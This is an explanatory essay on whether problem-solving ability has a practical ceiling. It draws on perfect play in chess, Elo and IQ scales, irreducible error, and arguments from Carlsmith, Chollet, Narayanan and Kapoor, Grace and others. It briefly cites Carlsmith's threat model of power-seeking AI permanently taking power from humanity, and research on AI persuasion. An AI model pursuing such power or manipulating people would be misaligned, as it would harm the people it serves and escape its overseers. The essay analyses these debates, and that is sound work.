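# Does problem-solving ability have a practical ceiling? The evidence from chess, Go, image recognition and human IQ

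## What it would mean for ability to have a ceiling

Tic-tac-toe has a best possible way to play, and most people find it in childhood. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw, so even a far more intelligent opponent could not beat a careful ten-year-old. Chess may have a similar limit at a much higher level of play, which no human or machine could exceed. A ceiling is harder to define for science, because nobody can list what moves are allowed or say what counts as winning.

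Problem-solving ability means how well a person or machine solves a stated range of problems with stated resources, such as time, computing power and information. The question of whether it has a practical ceiling comes up mostly in arguments about how far machines might outdo people. Those who expect a wide gap point to the machines that have already passed the best humans at chess, Go and image recognition, and to how much humans differ from one another in ability. Others reply that games are exceptions, that people are already close to the best possible at most tasks that matter, or that ability has no single scale that could have a top. A ceiling is a level of ability or score that no person or machine can pass, either at all or with any resources they are likely to have. At least four different things fit that description.

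### Four kinds of ceiling

The least interesting is the score ceiling, the highest score a test can give. A future professor of mathematics and a merely competent classmate can both get full marks on the same arithmetic test. Tests of AI systems have score ceilings too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The longest tasks in its collection take 16 hours, and Ord (2026) notes in passing in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that METR itself rules out using the current version for estimates beyond that. A system that could do a month's work unaided might score much the same on this test as one that could do a week's.

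Perfect play is a limit on performance itself, whatever the test. It means always choosing a move that keeps the best result the player can still guarantee against any opponent, as a careful player does at tic-tac-toe. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why perfect play must also exist in chess. Once the players have drawn colours, the game involves no chance, and both players can see everything. Every position therefore belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Two players of unlimited intellect would look at the board and, without moving a piece, either agree a draw or have one side resign.

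(Perfect play guarantees a result against the best opposition, which is not the same as winning as often as possible. If chess is a draw, a perfect player could steer every game into dull positions where even a mediocre opponent holds on, while a merely strong player who set awkward problems would win most of them.)

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes, because the outcome is partly random or information is missing. For example, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. In weather forecasting, the limit depends on how much is measured and how far ahead the forecast runs. Forecasters have far fewer measurements than the atmosphere has ways of varying, and small initial errors grow over time. Sotala writes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that many kinds of prediction need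 exponentially more measurements the further ahead they look. A more capable forecaster can make better use of the available measurements but can't make up for the missing ones.

Then there are resource limits on what anyone can compute or learn. A doctor who sees three cases of a rare disease in a whole career can learn only so much from them. On the computing side the standard example is chess again, because a perfect move exists and nobody can afford to find it by exhaustive search. Shannon's estimate starts from about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side therefore gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need, Shannon wrote, over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division actually comes out nearer 10¹⁰⁶ years. Nothing hangs on it.)

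That limit applies to only one method, though, and other games take less computation to solve than their size suggests. Nim, in which players take matches from piles, needs no search at all. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. Checkers took more work. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that it is a draw, using about 10¹⁴ calculations for a game with some 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for chess, which remains unsolved as of December 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Black is OK. White has a problem*).

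### When a ceiling is practical

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a theoretical ceiling exists without learning how far away it is or whether anyone will ever get near it. A practical ceiling is the level past which further improvement is either out of reach or makes almost no difference to results. In chess, for example, exhaustive search is out of reach, while in correspondence chess further improvement seems to have nearly stopped mattering.

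Correspondence chess players often have weeks for a move, and most events let them consult chess engines, programs that analyse positions far better than people do. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in draws, so results at that level seldom show who the better analyst is. Ratings at the top had stagnated, and the international correspondence chess federation asked Glickman for a new rating system, which it adopted in 2023.

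The 95% draw rate alone does not establish that these players are perfect. Two people with similar engines might also draw most of their games because they both overlook the same winning chances. A much deeper analyst could still beat both of them, so they would have reached a plateau rather than a ceiling.

### Where improvement could stop

Ord's paper concerns AI systems that help to build better AI systems, a loop that could make ability climb very fast for a while. People who model such a loop generally expect it to level off somewhere. Ord lists six places where that could happen:

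- Intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts, could lose a game in which the other side starts with the advantage, and might find some chaotic systems, or other agents, impossible to predict.
- Intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible algorithms and hardware, a mind would still have only so much to run on: the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and spreading to others is slow.
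- The hardware paradigm. The best silicon chip that anyone could make may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, may get much less out of a given amount of computing than some other design would.
- Training data. The data that exist, or that developers could collect in time, leave out a lot that some skills require, especially what people never put into words.
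- Earlier stalls. The climb may end before any of these points because of some limitation in the system that began it.

Perfect play and irreducible error both fall under the limits of intelligence itself, at the top of the list. Most of the other items are resource limits. The list rightly omits score ceilings, which restrict only what a test can detect. Ord mainly worries that people tend to skip to the top of the list and assume that runaway improvement would end only there. They therefore picture something all-knowing, when the process could stall far below that.

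A ceiling might also be hard to see in advance. If ability A grows in proportion to its own size, dA/dt = kA, it grows exponentially without limit. Subtracting a term that slows growth as A rises gives dA/dt = kA − kA²/M, and A then levels off at M. But when A is a hundredth of M, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would without that term, so fast early progress fits both equations about equally well.

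Ord also distinguishes a ceiling on ability from a limit on how fast it can grow. If every round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth cannot accelerate beyond a certain point, but ability can keep rising.

### Elo ratings

Two scales of ability come up constantly in this subject, and neither works like a ruler. An Elo rating is a number that a chess federation infers from a player's results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

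E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. An expected score is not a probability of winning: 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

After each game the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. The rules of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, set K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. If such a player draws with someone rated 200 points lower, they lose 2.6 points, because 10 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −2.6.

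The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave its predictions unchanged. FIDE's rules call the scale arbitrary. If all players improve together, their ratings need not move, and something like this seems to have happened recently. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) compares tournament games from before the Covid pandemic with games from September 2021 onwards. A much stronger version of the free engine Stockfish came out between the two periods, in September 2020. Draws, which are more common among strong players, rose from about 24% of games to about 28%, and players rated 2000 now drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before. Meanwhile, the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no record of the moves or of who studied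 with an engine, so the engine is only a possible cause. Even so, the episode suggests that play can improve without ratings rising, so flat ratings alone don't show that play has reached a ceiling.

Elo has no mark for perfection either. When one player wins every game, the formula cannot say how large the lead is, and FIDE's conversion table simply enters 800 points. Draws cause the opposite trouble. Imagine two correspondence players who draw 95% of their games, with the better one winning all the others. The better player's expected score is 0.525, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 points. A small gap can therefore mean that two players are equally good, or that the game has almost stopped registering the difference. (Elo is also a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress can look steady or exponential depending on which of the two one plots.)

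### IQ scores

An IQ score is a measure of a person's rank among people of the same age. Test makers scale the scores to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Someone with a score of 130 is in the top 2%, but the psychologist Richard Haier insists that this does not make them 30% more intelligent than the average person. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) contrasts IQ with inches and grams, where zero means none and 100 units are twice 50. Intelligence had no such scale at the time.

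It is also doubtful that equal gaps in IQ scores reflect equal gaps in ability. Haier calls the scores an interval scale, which would normally imply equal steps, but he also warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of one method for diagnosing learning disabilities, describes the scores as at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people but equal gaps in points need not be equal gaps in ability. Haier's example fits this view better than it fits an interval scale.

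IQ ranks people against each other, so the highest possible score depends on the size of the population. On the usual bell curve, roughly one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. Only about eight billion people are alive, so nobody can properly claim that score, however able they are.

### Better than the best human, and near the best possible

A superhuman machine is better at a task than the best human, but it may still be far from the best possible performance. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe and guessing coin tosses have no headroom, so no machine will ever be superhuman at either. When a machine beats the world chess champion, it proves that chess had at least as much headroom as the machine's lead. The win doesn't show how much better than the machine it is possible to play. The machine could be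 close to perfect play, or both it and the champion could be far below it.

People also make the reverse mistake of arguing that because a limit exists, humans must be close to it. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but points out that this does not mean humans are particularly near them. Showing that they are would require measuring how well people do now and comparing that with an estimate of the limit.

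Headroom depends on the conditions as well as the task. A grandmaster with two hours on the clock and no computer has more headroom than a correspondence player with weeks and an engine, although perfect play is the same for both. Perfect play defines the upper limit in chess, even though nobody can compute it. Physics has no similarly defined limit, because nobody knows which discoveries a better physicist could have made from the same evidence.

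## The case that people are far below any ceiling

People who think humans are far below the ceiling don't usually claim to know where it is. They argue that human ability is where it is for reasons that have little to do with how well a mind could possibly solve problems. One of the plainest statements comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on whether AI systems could permanently take power away from humanity. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, has in mind abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and writes that humans are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit" in them. The supporting argument takes only a couple of paragraphs and has three premises:

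1. Machines did not stop at the human level. They have approached or passed it in calculation, games and image recognition.
2. Similar brains differ greatly in what they can do. People vary in ability, and so do species.
3. The brain works under limits that machines escape, such as its number of cells, its energy supply and the speed of its signals.

Carlsmith concludes that systems free of some or all of the brain's limits could very likely learn, reason and solve problems much better than humans. The argument is mainly based on those limits, and the other two premises add further support.

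### Where the argument comes from

The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

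Good assumes in his definition that a machine could be more intelligent than the cleverest person. He comes closer to defending that assumption in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person wouldn't be worth building, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that an ordinary machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that "at double the cost" it could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the doubling. Later versions of the argument share the intuition that nothing special happens at the human level, so anyone who could build a machine that good could probably build a better one by spending more.

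In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) considered two possibilities. People might already be as intelligent as anything can be, or they might be at a local peak, from which no easy series of small changes leads to anything better. He found neither very plausible. He wrote that "it would be surprising if evolution happened to have recently hit" the upper bound, and argued that a local peak need not stop engineers, who, unlike evolution, can jump straight to a distant design.

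Physics, rather than coincidence, may explain why evolution stopped at human intelligence, though. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the possibility that physics limits how good any neuron-based brain can get. If so, people could be near the ceiling for brains but still far below the one for machines, and the argument would depend entirely on what machines can do that neurons can't.

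In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). A species whose intelligence rises slowly will start a civilisation about as soon as it is able to, so it will probably be near the minimum intelligence required when it does. This doesn't show how high the ceiling is. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short essay from 2011, likewise attributes the human level to accidents such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal.

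*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) uses the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence, "the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks". It distinguishes systems that do well because their makers optimised them for each task from systems that can pick up a new task with little or no specific training. This distinction affects how much the machine successes show about intelligence. A calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so its success is weak evidence about intelligence in Legg's sense. Ngo also describes ways AI could pass the human level without any single mind being much cleverer, such as many copies of an AI working together and learning from one another.

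Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss whether there is a practical ceiling in the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, opens with the answer "Very smart." They go further than Carlsmith, because they think machines could get near the physical limit on every point where the brain falls short of it.

### What the successes and the variation show

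Arithmetic is the clearest machine success. A cheap calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person ever has, so even the people best at arithmetic were far below what is possible. Machine victories at chess and Go support the same conclusion about the best human players.

Generalising from these tasks is harder because nobody picked them at random. A list of tasks at which machines beat people cannot include any that people already do as well as possible, such as tic-tac-toe, however many of those there are.

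Differences in ability among people show that most are below the best, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the best are far below a ceiling. A careful ten-year-old who already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly will often beat a four-year-old, so large differences can persist right up to a ceiling. Still, human brains all share one general design, and if modest differences between them produce large differences in results, then ability has not levelled off within the human range. It may keep rising beyond the top of that range, but this is an extrapolation.

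Carlsmith acknowledges that a single human with no education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of the practical difference between people and chimpanzees therefore comes from knowledge that earlier people accumulated, which weakens the inference from better brains to better results. But it also means that what people can achieve has risen enormously with little or no improvement in the brain, which suggests that earlier people were not at a limit.

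### The brain compared with a computer

Carlsmith gives rough figures for the brain and takes the speed comparisons from Bostrom's book:

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion clock cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second for optical signals, about a million times faster |
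| Size | About 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between them), all inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | As much as its owner can supply |

Computers also don't tire, and software is far easier to copy and edit than a brain.

The brain's 20-watt limit is a handicap only because machines can use more power, since the chips of 2024 were not more efficient. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's H100, then its latest AI chip, did about as many but drew 700 watts, or 35 times the power. Machines would therefore have much less room to surpass people if they were limited to 20 watts than if they could use the output of a power station.

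Erdil mainly disputes the comparison of switching rates, because one tick of a processor's clock is not one step of useful thought. On the chips of the time, an efficient matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network, took about 100 microseconds. A typical language model needed about 200 of them in sequence for each token (a word or part of a word), so each token took 20 milliseconds. That is 50 tokens a second, which Erdil equates to about 20 words. A fast typist types perhaps one word a second. The model was thus about 20 times faster than the typist, even though its chip's clock ran at least ten million times faster than synapses typically fire.

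Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what physics permits, not about how fast current systems think. They suppose that a machine needs 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. Transistors can switch at least 10⁹ times a second and neurons fire about 100 times, so the machine could still think 10⁹ ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000 times faster than a person. They consider 1,000 operations generous, but acknowledge that the figure covers only the spike and that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to work out whether a neuron will fire.

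In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that dedicated hardware could run about a million times faster than the brain if every connection in a network had its own multiplier. A network of 175 billion connections would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, about one per synapse, would cover about two square kilometres. The time light takes to cross such a chip would limit it to at most about 300,000 cycles a second, 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer proposed spreading the work over thousands of smaller chips, but signals would still take time to travel between them. So the hardware advantage is probably real, but a ratio of clock speeds is a poor estimate of its size.

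Speed is also different from ability. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) adapts an example from the novelist Vernor Vinge to argue against people who expect faster chips alone to bring greater intelligence. He says a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, but conceded that this is speculation until someone tries it on a simulated dog.

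The case is less speculative for people, because extra time often lets them solve problems they would otherwise fail. Someone who thought 10,000 times faster could fit about five working years of thought into an hour. That would help enormously on a mathematics problem with a deadline, but not in predicting a coin toss.

### Could the limit lie just above us?

Walsh expects machines to surpass people, and in 2016 thought it would take 30 or 40 years, but doubts that they will then quickly reach far higher levels. One reason is that physics limits any thinking machine. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that humans are close to the limit, but also "little reason why any such limits are necessarily far beyond our own intelligence".

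Yampolskiy replies that limits definitely exist but "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice". That is true, but it doesn't answer Walsh, who never denied that they may be far away. Yampolskiy also speculates that physical constants might change faster than machines improve, and ends by calling the question open. He concedes that some tasks have a maximum level of performance that machines can reach, such as checkers, where nobody can improve on a complete solution.

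The hardware comparison is a better reply, because Walsh accepts that the physical limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than the biological limits on a brain. The uncertainty is therefore less evenly balanced than the objection implies. The remaining possibility is that limits might emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. Walsh's analogy is Dunbar's number, a supposed maximum of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person. But this number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates. If the correlation reflects a real limit, that limit rises with brain size, as Carlsmith would expect.

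They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that a system could improve forever and still have a ceiling. If its ability starts at 1 and the gains are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, it never reaches 2. (In an example from Chalmers, a system with successive gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on would level off about 21% above where it began.) Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows without limit. This is correct, but the sum grows extremely slowly. It takes over 12,000 terms to reach 10 and about 10⁴³ to reach 100, so a machine that improved in this way would still have a very firm practical ceiling, despite having no theoretical one.

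### How much better, and at what?

If all three premises are true, there is some room above human performance on the tasks where machines already beat people, and probably on others where people run short of time, memory or attention. The premises don't establish how much room there is, so they aren't enough to support Carlsmith's "much better". They also don't cover tasks where chance or missing information sets the limit.

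Chalmers proposes a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He suggests that Alan Turing differed from an average person by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person "nothing of importance". The example shows that a small gap in ability can matter a great deal when it separates solving a problem from failing to solve it, but not that the next gap will matter as much. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. In an earlier paper on Good's thesis, Yudkowsky had identified the returns on reinvesting cognitive work as the key issue, and remarked that hardly anyone had tried to treat the thesis formally.

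Others answer that the gain in intelligence may not need to be large. Yudkowsky and Soares think a strong advantage on one or two dimensions could be decisive. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated others without having better brains, although disease and local allies contributed much to the conquest. Chalmers similarly argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

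Carlsmith's argument about danger requires even less. The systems need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, and they could be only moderately better than people. Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions, but replies that houses do too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. The comparison works for a machine that is better at nearly everything. If a machine is better at only some things, the argument depends on which ones, because a calculator's superiority at arithmetic is no evidence that anyone could be much more persuasive than the best human persuader. Chalmers regards how far different cognitive abilities rise together as an open question.

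## The case that people are already near the ceiling

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that problem-solving ability has limits. A smaller group thinks that people are already close to those limits, or at least that machines couldn't get far past people in any way that matters. They have quite different reasons, and an answer to one often doesn't address the others.

### Intelligence as a ratio

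François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, made a much-disputed version of this case in a series of posts in March 2026. The economics writer Noah Smith quoted them that July on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet objected to treating intelligence as a quantity like height, which could keep growing until some machine had an IQ of 10,000. (IQ is a rank, so that number would be meaningless.) He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where more work eventually makes hardly any difference.

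Roundness has a ceiling. One standard measure of it is the surface area of a sphere with the same volume as the object, divided by the object's surface area. A cube scores 0.81, a regular 20-sided die scores 0.94, and a perfect sphere scores 1, the highest possible score.

The ratio goes back to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving aside a weight for how much each task matters, a task contributes roughly

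skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and Chollet averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information that a learner has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives along the way. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that did best in practice. Suppose two students with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 0.4 units of experience and the other 0.9. The bottom line of the fraction is 0.5 for the first student and 1 for the second, so on this task the first is twice as intelligent, although they now perform equally well.

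Such a ratio would have a maximum because a set of observations contains only so much information about what comes next, and no learner can extract more than that. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, which criticises Chollet's posts, Alex Towell identifies the theoretical optimum as Solomonoff induction. This method, which no real computer could carry out, considers every pattern that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

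It is much less clear that people are near the maximum. Chollet concedes in his posts that even smart individuals aren't quite there, and in 2019 he saw no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. The main evidence that they are close is that people learn a great deal from very few examples. ARC, a puzzle test that Chollet published with his 2019 paper, usually gives about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Towell puts the average human score at about 85% and grants that people are close to optimal at this kind of learning.

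That seems too generous. Chollet built ARC around knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as that objects persist and can be counted, and he meant the puzzles to be solvable without practice. People therefore do well partly because of how he designed the test. Their lead over the AI systems that Towell had in mind doesn't show that people are near the optimum either, only that those systems were further from it.

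A more serious difficulty is that the bound applies to learning efficiency, not to what a learner can eventually do. If people extract 80% of what an optimal learner would from the same evidence, the optimal learner gets only 1.25 times as much out of it, which fits the picture of a nearly round ball. But a machine no more efficient than a person could study a thousand times as much evidence. Chollet insists on this distinction and warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. A machine could therefore solve far more problems than any person without being more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

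Chollet anticipates part of this in his posts. He says machines will have more speed, working memory and recall, but people can mostly get the same advantages from tools. Towell considers this the weakest step in the argument. Someone can store 500 variables in a notebook but still think about only seven or so at once, and may never notice a pattern that depends on all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Every part of a protein affects how the others fold, and scientists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades without solving it.

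Towell goes too far, though, in suggesting that people must lose such patterns when they work through the variables a few at a time. Imagine 500 switches, each set at random, and a lamp that lights when an odd number of them are on. You can't predict the lamp better than chance from seven of the switches, or even from 499. But a child who knows the rule can predict it by going down the list and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. The hard part is discovering the rule, since 500 switches contain about 10¹⁵ groups of seven, and none of those groups would reveal it.

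Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built and now use. But his claim would then be only that people equipped with AlphaFold and its successors are near the ceiling, which would not limit how far a machine could surpass a person without such tools.

In his essay, Smith is partly sympathetic to Chollet. He asks why daily life had changed so little when an AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and considers whether intelligence has diminishing returns. A year earlier, he had suggested that people may be near the theoretical maximum at a few things they specialise in, such as judgement and finding patterns in sparse data. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but on where to get lunch he would sound like any fairly smart person. The slow pace of change is only weak evidence that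 people are near a maximum, because slow institutions would have the same effect. Smith quotes another writer, Ruxandra Teslo, who blames those institutions.

In the second half of the essay, Smith objects to Chollet, suggesting that the world may be full of "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain to someone else. Human language seems to work this way. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind it and made little progress, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding those laws. If economies or plasmas behave similarly, a team of people with ordinary computers could not match an AI, because people can share only what they can explain to one another. Nobody knows how common such laws are. Language may be an unusually favourable case, since people have written down an enormous number of examples.

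Chollet had argued along related lines in 2017, in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that all intelligence is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. Yudkowsky replied the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* that this average includes worlds with no patterns at all, and ours isn't one of them. Laplace's rule, for example, puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It gains nothing on a fair coin but soon learns the bias of any loaded one, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. A person is more general again, because a person can also spot a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails.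 Yudkowsky saw no reason for the progression to end with humans. By 2019 Chollet had accepted that the problems our universe poses are not an even sample of all possible ones, though he still thought human intelligence highly specialised. (Towell uses the same theorem against Chollet, to argue that people must be poor at problems evolution never tested them on. Yudkowsky's reply works against that too.)

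### Chess as the exception

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess has misled people about how much room there is above human performance. They identify slowness as the main human weakness. Chess rewards rapid calculation, so machines win easily, and a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Most real tasks don't require long calculations at high speed or fast reactions. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest.

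*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that machines will far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. It suggests that in many of the others, irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit it sets. Narayanan's slides on the paper separate three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing; and lack of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking would help most with computational limits.

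Narayanan and Kapoor commit themselves to two predictions:

- **Forecasting.** AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They have in mind "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".
- **Persuasion.** They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

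The predictions can be proved wrong because they compare AI with people using only simple tools. Elsewhere, the essay says that AI isn't more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with the help of AI. That would be hard to disprove, because a person who copies an AI's answers will do as well as the AI.

These predictions can't be clearly refuted, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Human forecasters have well-known minor faults such as poor calibration (events they call 80% likely don't happen 80% of the time), and human persuaders run out of patience. If an AI beat people only by avoiding these faults, it isn't clear whether the predictions would have failed. The condition about self-interest also excludes a lot of existing evidence. In one set of experiments, the most an AI persuaded people to do was donate a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity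 anyway.

A forecaster's record can't settle the argument, because it doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible. Suppose someone gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, and 60 of them happen. Perhaps all 100 were uncertain and nobody could have done better. But the record would look the same if 60 were bound to happen and the other 40 were not, and someone who understood them better could have told which was which. The case is weaker still for persuasion, because persuaders often fail due to the other person's resistance rather than chance, and the essay gives little reason to think that the best human persuaders have found every way to overcome it.

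A 2010 study seems to offer more direct evidence that forecasting has little room to improve. Daniel Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had errors only 3% smaller than simple statistical models on sports and 6% smaller on film revenues. Even the simple models may have been close to the limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. He compares forecasts using Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The markets improved on that by about 0.04 in the sports data, while professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site where most of the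 questions are geopolitical. So the sports figures greatly understate how predictable world events are. But the comparison only measures the predictability people have already found, so it can't be used to judge how much more they could find.

Alexander then tries to guess how much is left. On a scale where professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50 and a perfect score is 100, three different analogies put the best possible AI at 56, 65 and 85. If a market of skilled forecasters gave an event a 50% chance and the event did then happen, these AIs would on average have said 54%, 56% and 62%. The highest figure assumes that people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess, which is precisely what Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The lowest is a gain so small that they might not call it meaningful, although Alexander would be excited by it. Overall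 he thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. (*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, goes further and counts both predictions as already wrong or soon to be.)

### Tasks with little left to gain

In 2022, Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, published a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. She points out that AI can do vastly better than people only at tasks that leave room for improvement, and many tasks don't. People can already do some tasks about as well as anyone could, such as playing tic-tac-toe or reliably solving a Rubik's cube. Other tasks, such as predicting chaotic systems, become intractable soon after the human level.

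Grace's most interesting category is tasks where people already get most of the available value. She guesses that forks are 95% as good as they can be. If so, even a designer a thousand times cleverer than today's could make a fork only about 5% more useful. Much ordinary work may be like this. For example, most people already take a sensible route to the shops and cook a decent dinner.

Grace herself guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, though she doesn't think this is obvious. She expects plenty where people use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic, or where thinking takes up most of the time and finishing twice as fast makes the work twice as valuable. Competitive tasks are harder to classify. A brilliant AI prosecutor could beat any human defence lawyer, but if the defence had an equally brilliant AI, trials might come out much as they do now, and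 nobody would benefit from the lawyers' much greater ability.

The fork argument works only while the task stays the same. Candles in 1800 may have been nearly as good as candles can be, but lighting still improved because people invented the light bulb. An estimate that adds up the room for improvement in existing tasks leaves out whatever a better problem-solver would do instead.

Nate Soares replied to Grace's list on Twitter with four brief points, including that ribosomes show "cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell, following instructions in its genes. Soares presumably means that physics allows extremely powerful technology at that scale, and that people lack it because they haven't worked out how to design it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks engineering is nearly finished, but it is weaker evidence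 that people lack such technology because they can't think well enough. Evolution produced the ribosome without any thought, by trial and error over an immense time, so a designer might also need a great many experiments.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind could be beyond people in the way that people are beyond dogs. He compares minds to general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, Deutsch thinks that any creature that can create explanations at all, as people can and dogs can't, is a universal explainer, and could in principle understand anything that any other mind could. A machine might be faster or have a larger memory, but in his view people can make up for both with paper, computers or eventually additions to the brain.

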